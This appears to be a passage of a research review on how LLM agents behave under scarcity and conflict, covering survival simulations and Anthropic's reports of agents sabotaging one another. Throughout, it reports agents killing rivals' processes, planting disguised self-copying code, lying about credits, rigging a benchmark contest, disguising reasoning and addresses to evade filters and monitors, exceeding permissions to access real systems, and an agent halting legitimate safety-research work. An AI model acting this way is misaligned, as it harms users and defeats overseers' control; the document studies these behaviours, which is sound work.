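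The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could let it last up to 20 more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami don't report the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, so there may have been only six per model.

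The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. An agent could also have avoided the poison for the sake of the task, since it can't collect the treasure if it dies on the way.

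### Raising the cost of living

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity in steps, so it could show how aggression changes as resources shrink, which a test at one extreme can't. Sixteen agents, all running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could gather food, trade, rest, train or attack one another on a 9-by-9 grid. They died if they ran out of food, and the prompt gave no advice on strategy. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and changed only how much food each agent used per turn.

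| Upkeep | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Trade peaked at an upkeep of 5. Pasichnyk compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, according to which people and animals perform best under moderate stress. However, every upkeep level except the lowest, including 5, was tested in only one run.

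Agents made fewer attacks in total as upkeep rose, mostly because they died sooner and had fewer turns. The share of their actions that were attacks fell only slightly, from about one in eight at an upkeep of 2 to one in ten at an upkeep of 7.

Food was scarce even in the easiest setting. The eight food sources produced 24 units a turn, enough to feed at most 12 of the 16 agents at an upkeep of 2, and only 3 at an upkeep of 7. The experiment therefore compares only different levels of scarcity, and aggression might still rise when food first becomes scarce. Only three or four agents survived at an upkeep of 2, far fewer than the food could have supported.

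In another run, Pasichnyk kept upkeep at 2 but let half the agents propose reproduction and the other half accept or refuse. No agent attacked, and 12 of the 19 agents, including three offspring, were alive at the end. The grid was smaller and the game shorter, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the same model, with the same upkeep, can fight constantly or not at all depending on what other actions it can take.

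### When thinking uses up energy

Agents on a real cluster use up their budget by thinking, not by walking around a grid. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built this cost into their simulation. Each time an agent generates text, including its private reasoning, it pays

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, where T is the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and S is the model's size in billions of weights. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model with 4 billion weights and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and share the reward if several answer the same one correctly. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another agent donates some.

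Five agents, all running on small open models, played for 30 rounds with 12 questions per round. The prompt made staying active their main motivation and set them the goal of maximising either their own energy or the group's total. The researchers ran each version five times.

With the individual goal, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every run. The two larger models ran out of energy in every run, after about 14 and 5 rounds on average, and no agent donated anything. With the shared goal, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models. This kept the larger models active for longer, but the model that donated the most ran out of energy in two of the five runs. None of the five agents now earned as much energy from questions as it spent, partly because of the donations.

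Changing the goal affected behaviour more than making questions scarce did. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions to six, the small models with the individual goal still survived every round. Agents chose the same question more often, about 17 times per run instead of 13. The scarcity was mild, though, because each of the five agents could still have its own question.

In a separate experiment with all 12 questions, agents could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, and only with the individual goal. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and gained it nothing, since its goal was to have more energy, not to finish ahead of the others. The result therefore shows an absence of spite, but not whether agents would take a rival's resources if they could keep them. The experiment also didn't combine sabotage with scarcity.

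Before each round, agents could recommend actions to one another. Agents with the individual goal were a little less considerate in their advice, more often steering several others towards the same question, which would have split the reward. Hansen and colleagues warn that five runs with small models can't establish general patterns, and that a differently worded prompt might change the results.

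### Five versions of one town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared different models under the same conditions. The simulation ran for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and ten agents, each with a role such as engineer or conflict mediator. Agents had to keep earning energy to stay alive. They could vote on laws, lend each other credits, steal, punch and burn down buildings. The town's rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

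Four versions of the town each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four models. The crime figures below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company behind the study. The last column counts the times agents claimed to have run out of credits when the credit records showed they had not.

| Model | Crimes | Alive at the end | False claims of having no credits |
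|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 7 |

Starvation and crime did not go together. The Gemini agents all survived and committed the most crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to maintain their energy supply and died within a week. The Grok agents lasted about four days.

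The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they lied the most about what they had. An agent that still had credits would announce that it had none and was about to shut down, and ask others to send it one. Credits were useful for many purposes and the rules banned deception, so lying to get them comes closer to power-seeking than anything the agents did in the Energy Society.

An agent's behaviour also depended on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Agents running on the same model could also differ greatly. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents together committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count, while the third committed only 3. The company's count for the town was 352.

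The figures for each town come from one representative run. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs produced different numbers but the same overall pattern, and they caution against using the results to rank models. They also chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

How often agents attack appears to depend more on the model family than on the degree of scarcity. Attack rates ranged from 0% to 83% across the eight models Masumori and Ikegami tested under identical conditions. In Pasichnyk's study of a single model, attacks made up about 9% to 14% of actions across a wide range of upkeep. The two studies measured attacks differently and in different worlds, so a firmer comparison would vary both the model and the food supply, from plenty to famine, in the same world.

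### Lying about the next attack

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared biosphere to protect as well as rivals to fight. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini played for up to 40 turns, each linked to about five neighbours. They could build polluting industry, clean industry and armies. Polluting industry depleted the biosphere, as did any armies that clean industry didn't offset. An agent with a larger army than its neighbour could seize some of that neighbour's industry.

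All the agents lost if the biosphere ran out. Otherwise, they could win together by lasting until the end, or one could win alone by eliminating the rest. The researchers deceived the agents by telling them that clean industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage.

In half of an exploratory set of 96 games, agents could see their neighbours' holdings. Seeing the holdings nearly tripled the number of attacks, but it also raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 3.5% to 22.6%. In the 48 games without this information, agents lost the whole biosphere 39 times. Fighting may have protected the biosphere by destroying armies and industry that would otherwise have consumed it.

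Announcing attacks a turn ahead had a similar effect. The biosphere ran out in 7% of games, down from 40%, but the agents' survival rate also fell, from 65% to 35%. This would be a success on a measure of how well the commons lasted, even though most of the agents were eliminated.

Agents did something other than what they had announced 44% of the time when the researchers hadn't mentioned lying, and 65% of the time when the researchers had permitted it. In most of these cases, the agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or attacked someone other than the announced target. No more than about 2% of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but some agents may have changed their plans when the situation changed.

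In a further test, Bhandary and colleagues told agents how much of the biosphere was left. When the game began with a small stock, knowing that the resource was scarce reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per game. When it began with a large stock, the information made agents less careful, and they left 57% of it at the end instead of 73%. Each figure averages five games. They write in their abstract that information about the biosphere reduced its depletion, but it increased depletion when the stock was large.

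### Crowding without conflict

In other simulations, agents share a limited resource but can't attack one another. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, language-model agents managed a resource that regrew if they didn't take too much. According to Bhandary and colleagues, letting the agents talk to one another reduced overuse.

More recent models can fail in the opposite way, by leaving capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two. In one test with GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten agents left unserved saw how crowded A had been and all switched to B. The eight that B couldn't serve then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 runs,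 and the group took four rounds to finish work that the servers could have done in two.

In another test, A had broken down and recovered, but the status page still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues showed the nine agents that still had jobs a record of one successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

which can reach 8. When the instructions explained that A could recover and would then stay up, agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose A, so only six jobs got done and B stood idle. Each agent had a 6/9 chance of success at A, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to B. If each had instead chosen A at random with probability 7/9, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

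All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, left capacity unused in tests of this kind. With Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread out the requests and led to more completed jobs. The agents got in each other's way because they reasoned alike, not because they were in conflict, so an operator could reduce the problem simply by numbering them.

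More capable models may be worse at sharing a limited resource without overloading it. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Requests exceeded capacity 72.5% of the time in groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53.8% in groups of smaller models. If agents had chosen at random, with the probability of a request matched to capacity, requests would have exceeded capacity only 26% to 31% of the time in the settings tested. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions also differed between the two sets of models.

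Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the effect of making agents more sophisticated depends on the capacity available per agent. He used seven agents built on very small models, such as GPT-2, and gave them only a list of recent demand figures. Giving the agents different models, the ability to learn from results and a tendency to form groups increased overloads when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and reduced overloads when there was more room. With room for only one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, compared with the 26% that would be expected if each of the seven agents requested it at random with probability 1/7.

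The scoring explains much of that result. An agent won a point by asking when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. When there was room for only one agent, the group scored best if exactly two asked, because the resource overloaded and the five that held back won. Agents that learned from their scores therefore had little reason to prevent overloads. Johnson also added variety and learning, which are different from the intelligence of a single model, and the tendency to form groups came from code he wrote around the models.

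### Are the agents acting out a story?

In the simulations where agents fight, the setting often resembles fiction. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories of people fighting over scarce food. A model told that it will die without energy, and that it can get some by killing its neighbour, may just continue the story. Its behaviour would then be little evidence of what it would do to get more processor time for a task such as checking a contract.

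Masumori and Ikegami agree that the behaviour comes from human text, but they regard it as a genuine survival instinct. They tested this by adding a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks without that sentence were not just game-playing.

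The drop could mean that the agent wanted to survive and became less concerned on learning that death was only part of a game, or that it was acting out a story and changed its behavior to suit a new kind of story. If there were only six trials with each prompt, a difference this large would also arise by chance about 8% of the time. The extra sentence added a cue but left the prompt's mentions of energy, death and killing in place. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference.

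Talk of survival doesn't reliably make agents violent. The Energy Society's agents had survival as their main motivation but almost never harmed one another, and most of Masumori and Ikegami's models preferred to starve or share. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". That sounds more like tragic fiction than a survival instinct. If models are acting out stories, which story they act out seems to depend on the model and the people or agents around it.

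The server experiments had no survival story and produced crowding instead of fighting. But their agents had no means of attack, so the experiments can't show whether aggression depends on such a story. Some aggression over scarce resources clearly doesn't, since DeepMind's reinforcement-learning agents learned to shoot rivals over apples without being trained on any text. However, they learned this over millions of training steps, so their behavior doesn't show what a language model would do when it first encounters a shortage.

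A better test would keep the means of attack the same and change how the situation is described. Two agents could share a server on which either can free memory by ending the other's process. Half the prompts would describe this in terms of energy and death, and the other half in terms of quotas and jobs, with the same payoffs. The experimenters would also vary the amount of spare memory. If attacks happened only with the survival wording, that would support the role-play explanation. If they also happened with the technical wording, and became more common as memory ran short, that would show that scarcity has an effect of its own.

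If the wording of prompts causes the behavior, operators can leave survival language out and check the notes agents pass to one another. If scarcity causes it, they would need to guarantee each agent enough memory for its job or prevent it from ending other agents' processes. Preventing agents from ending one another's processes would work in either case, because an agent that is acting out a story can still destroy another agent's work if it has real access to a server.

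## What agents do when others block their task

Agents have also attacked one another during ordinary technical work, not just in simulations where they compete for food. Anthropic found one such conflict by accident and later staged others.

### Maths problems in a shared directory

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a group of Mythos 5 agents that the company had set to work on maths problems. The agents were independent of one another, but a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same directory. There they shared files, tools and a cap on how many requests they could send to other software.

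Many of the agents stopped the processes of agents they shared resources with and tried to keep their own running. Some disguised their processes or ran decoys. Others wrote background programs that kept removing duplicates.

The agents had at least two possible reasons for removing the others. Agents that write to the same files can spoil each other's work, and every request one agent sent used up part of the shared cap. Only the shared cap involves competition for a rivalrous resource, and Anthropic's account doesn't separate the two reasons.

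Some agents also wrongly believed that an automated filter was reading their reasoning and stopping their processes when it found certain keywords, so they decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". These agents didn't think they had a rival, but their response is still concerning because they tried to evade what they took to be a safety control.

Anthropic found the conflict through automated monitoring, which covers most of the models' use inside the company. The monitoring detected Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Conflicts between agents were rarer still. Anthropic observed only this one, though it involved many agents.

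That low rate doesn't show how likely agents are to fight once they get in each other's way. Suppose one completion in a million comes from agents that share a workspace by mistake. If half of those completions involved a fight, the monitoring would still find only one fight in 2 million completions. Fights would become more common as operators put more agents on the same machines, even if the models didn't change.

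Anthropic discussed the episode again in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, Anthropic classed the agents' behaviour as destructive action in pursuit of a goal that people had set. The company judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

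The Chinese article also describes a case in which one agent stopped a group's work without force. Anthropic had asked several agents to look for training data that would tend to make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. After three days, a supervisor noticed that work was slow and found that one agent had written in the group's shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. The others had then refused to continue too, though they could have ignored the note or worked around its author. Anthropic called the episode worrying because such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it spread.

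The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic takes too much comfort from misaligned actions being "in service of goals". He also questions whether the company would notice if its models behaved badly. In about 141,000 test runs, models could have reached the open internet, and Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI. Monitoring that missed this could also have missed fights between agents.

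### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that deliberately created a conflict between agents, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, researchers started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. The researchers told one agent to convert it to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The agents had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

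Each agent had its own machine, so the experiment did not make compute scarce. The agents fought over control of the backend, which could end up in only one language and so was, in Fearon's terms, hard to divide.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's processes, disabled one another's accounts and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Some of this code copied itself, which was the closest the agents came to expansion, though they were using it to try to win a dispute over a single program.

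Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

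Anthropic counted some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. The company notes that its most capable models often succeeded in locking others out before they resolved the conflict. On a live service, even a one-hour lockout can make another user lose an hour of work.

The agents often seemed to know that they were doing harm. A Mythos Preview agent considering whether to revoke the others' access called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable. An Opus 4.8 agent later wrote that it had "behaved badly" by hiding a process. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. Asking as soon as they noticed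 the conflict would have prevented the damage.

### Choosing a winner

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest, agreeing to measure the backend's performance in each language and keep the fastest version. Like drawing lots, a contest can settle a dispute without a fight when the thing in dispute can't be divided.

In the example Anthropic describes, however, the Rust agent tried to bias the contest by looking for measures that the others would accept but that would probably favour Rust. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen shopping for metrics. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

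It is odd that the losers agreed to the contest. Suppose each agent had a one-in-three chance of winning a fight, and a fight had an even chance of ruining the backend for everyone. Each agent would then have a one-in-six chance of completing its task by fighting. If the Rust agent had an 80% chance of winning the contest and the others had 10% each, the contest gave the Rust agent much better odds than fighting and gave the other two worse odds. Agents that cared only about their assigned language should have refused or held out for different tests. Unless they misjudged their chances, the losers must also have cared about ending the conflict or settling it by a fair procedure.

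*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post on the experiment, treats this outcome as a failure and points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for under an agreement they knew nothing about. The contest replaced a fight between agents with a decision that the agents had no authority to make. It might have been a good way to choose a language if the agents had presented the result to the users as a recommendation.

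The post also warns against treating 98% as a forecast for real deployments. The researchers chose incompatible tasks and gave the agents full administrative rights over the shared machine, a combination the researchers consider rare in normal use. They also tested only Claude models. The experiment shows how a conflict can develop once it starts, but it doesn't measure how often conflicts start. They can start without a researcher arranging them, as in the case of the maths agents, where a launching error caused one.

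### A flooded job queue

Another of Anthropic's experiments did involve scarcity. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

The agents' behaviour makes sense if asking more often improves an agent's chances. Suppose ten agents are waiting for one slot, and the system gives it to a randomly chosen request. If nine agents ask once a second and the tenth asks 30 times, the tenth gets the slot 77% of the time (30/39). Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back to a 10% chance, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. This is a Tullock contest in which the agents compete with requests instead of money. Sending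 a request takes an agent almost no effort, so it has little reason to stop.

An agent whose request fails gains no compute, money or access to use elsewhere. The flood was therefore overuse of a commons, with no sign of power-seeking. Anthropic blames the flood on the agents' similarity, as it does the pricing collusion. The company doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so its figures show that the agents wasted a great many requests, but not how much work they lost.

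Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but notes that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends building quotas and minimum waiting times into the system itself. These limits would work even with uncooperative agents. They would also remove the reason to send so many requests, because if the system read only ten a minute, an eleventh would be useless.

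A June 2026 report comes closer to the original worry about compute. It describes a coding agent that cancelled other agents' jobs on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The anecdote shows at most that this can happen. Its significance depends on details such as whether the agent knew whose jobs they were, whether it needed the processors for its own task, and whether it would have cancelled a person's jobs as readily.

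### Agents without rivals

Agents also break rules to finish their work when they have no rivals, so we need to compare against lone agents to know what effect rivals have. The system card for Mythos 5 describes an agent that got round a network filter after writing in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls". Another agent lacked permission to edit files it had been asked to edit, so it planted a script that would grant the permission and then delete itself. The agent told the user what it had done. Anthropic saw self-deleting workarounds like this in fewer than one in 100,000 completions.

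The August *Risk Report*, again relayed by 凤凰网, describes an agent that was less open about what it was doing. Anthropic asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public web page but prohibited it from using the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent tried again with the address disguised so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. In its reasoning, it described this second attempt as a harmless check of the connection. A technique for decoding the model's internal activity indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction.

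Earlier models did similar things. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software into an account, to complete tasks. A token can be useful for many purposes, so collecting tokens without permission looks more like power-seeking than getting past a single filter does. Anthropic nevertheless concluded in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals.

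The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, each involving a single agent, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic, the agents kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except for some that tried to abandon the task. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

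Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could easily have missed an agent that took too much processing time on an internal cluster. The results therefore can't show how often lone agents take compute.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced a much higher rate. Researchers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. As in the other cybersecurity tests, it was running without the usual safeguards against misuse. In this test, the agents also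 helped each other break the rules. Anderson notes that agents in different runs left messages for one another in public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created, so these runs are not a clean baseline for lone agents.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the cybersecurity incidents partly on its own security failures and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults in the models can arise without a rival and could explain much of what the maths agents and the backend agents did.

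Unlike a filter, a rival can respond. An agent that gets past a filter can go back to its task, but if it stops a rival's process, the rival may restart it a minute later and add a program that stops the agent's own process. Even a precaution against the next attack, such as a program that removes anything unfamiliar, looks like an attack to the other agents, which is the security dilemma on a small scale. Competition may therefore have made the sabotage escalate, even if it didn't create the willingness to break rules.

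### Mistake, zeal or power-seeking

Some of these conflicts may have started because the agents didn't understand who they were dealing with. Some maths agents blamed a filter, and the backend agents mistook colleagues with different instructions for saboteurs. The agents often made peace once they worked out that their instructions conflicted. But some used force after they had recognised the others as colleagues, and the Mythos Preview agent weighed the harm before deciding what to do. A misunderstanding can more easily explain why a conflict starts than why an agent would hide its part in it.

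An agent can also be mistaken about what it is allowed to do. The Mythos 5 system card describes an agent that edited a running job despite a human's prohibition, which both it and its supervising agent had noted. The agent justified the edit by citing the supervising agent's approval. An agent might similarly take control of a machine because it believes its user would want this, and so seek power out of a mistaken idea of its job. Better information about its permissions would correct an honest mistake, but not motivated reasoning, in which the agent concludes that it has permission because it needs permission to continue.

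Overzealous task completion fits more of the cases. It applies to agents with and without rivals, and it explains why the agents targeted the specific thing in their way, whether a filter, a file permission or another agent's process. When Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training, it found no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising actions that weren't at least roughly aimed at the task. Anderson also reads the backend experiment this way, and expects that as training becomes more aggressive, overeager agents will turn ever subtler mistakes into conflicts, even when they are supposed to cooperate.

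Behaviour that comes from zeal for a task can still be unsafe. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks out of zeal for chess. It differs in how far it goes, which depends partly on how hard an agent's task is and what tools it has. An agent that locks others out of one server to finish a conversion job could, with the same disposition, do much more damage in a job that required control of a whole cluster.

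By the definition used here, some of the backend agents did seek power. They locked the others out to gain sole control of the machine, which their task didn't permit. But they sought power over only one backend, for one job. If they had wanted power more generally, we would expect them to take accounts and machines unrelated to the conversion, or to keep control after settling the dispute. Some Mythos agents instead gave back access they had taken away.

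Agents that attack a rival's process rarely set out to gather resources in general, perhaps because their tasks are short. Suppose that obtaining extra compute without permission takes an hour and then doubles an agent's speed. An agent with 90 minutes of work left would finish 15 minutes later than if it had carried on, while an agent with 40 hours left would save 19 hours. Stopping a rival's process takes seconds and helps at once, so even an agent with a short task can gain from it. Short tasks therefore discourage hoarding somewhat but do very little to discourage sabotage, and agents will have more reason to hoard as they take on longer jobs.

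Agents also hold back when they are unlikely to succeed, and because of habits they learn from human writing. Most people don't respond to a difficult maths problem by trying to gain power over others. Such habits may explain the passive agents in the backend experiment, which gave up and refused to escalate while their task was still unfinished. We would not expect that from agents that were zealous about their task or wanted power.

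Making agents less zealous also carries risks. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks to others, helped make them defer to their peers during the Hugging Face attack. Anderson reports that some agents continued the attack because others were already taking part. An agent that readily gives up its task avoids conflict with other agents, but it may also join a group that is doing something wrong. Training agents to resist exploitation could instead make them cling to their current goal even when a human wants them to drop it.

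### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different responses to changes that experimenters could make:

| Main cause | Agents learn who the others are | Everyone gets ample capacity | The task is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Attacks stop | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
| Overzealous completion | Attacks continue if the others are still in the way | Attacks stop if capacity was the obstacle | Attacks stop |
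| Power-seeking | Attacks continue if they bring control | Agents take the spare capacity too | Agents keep what they have taken |

Anthropic's experiments only partly address the first of these tests. Many agents made peace after working out what the others had been told to do, but some had already won by then. Telling half the agents about the others' instructions at the start would show how much of the violence came from misunderstanding.

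The other two tests have not been run. In the maths case, nobody raised the cap on requests to see whether the attacks stopped. The job-queue experiment would need runs with room for every job, and the backend experiment would need runs in which each agent had its own backend. Researchers could also leave spare credentials and idle machines where the agents could reach them, though neither would help with the conversion, and watch the agents for a few hours after they finished. An agent that ignored the spare machines and shut down its defensive programs would have been protecting its task.

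Another control would replace the rival agents with a faulty script. One agent would work alone while the script undid its work as often as a rival would have. If the agent disguised its processes and revoked the script's access as quickly as it would a rival's, the attacks would have little to do with competition between agents. If it fixed the script and moved on, but fought when another agent interfered in the same way, the presence of a rival would explain the attacks.
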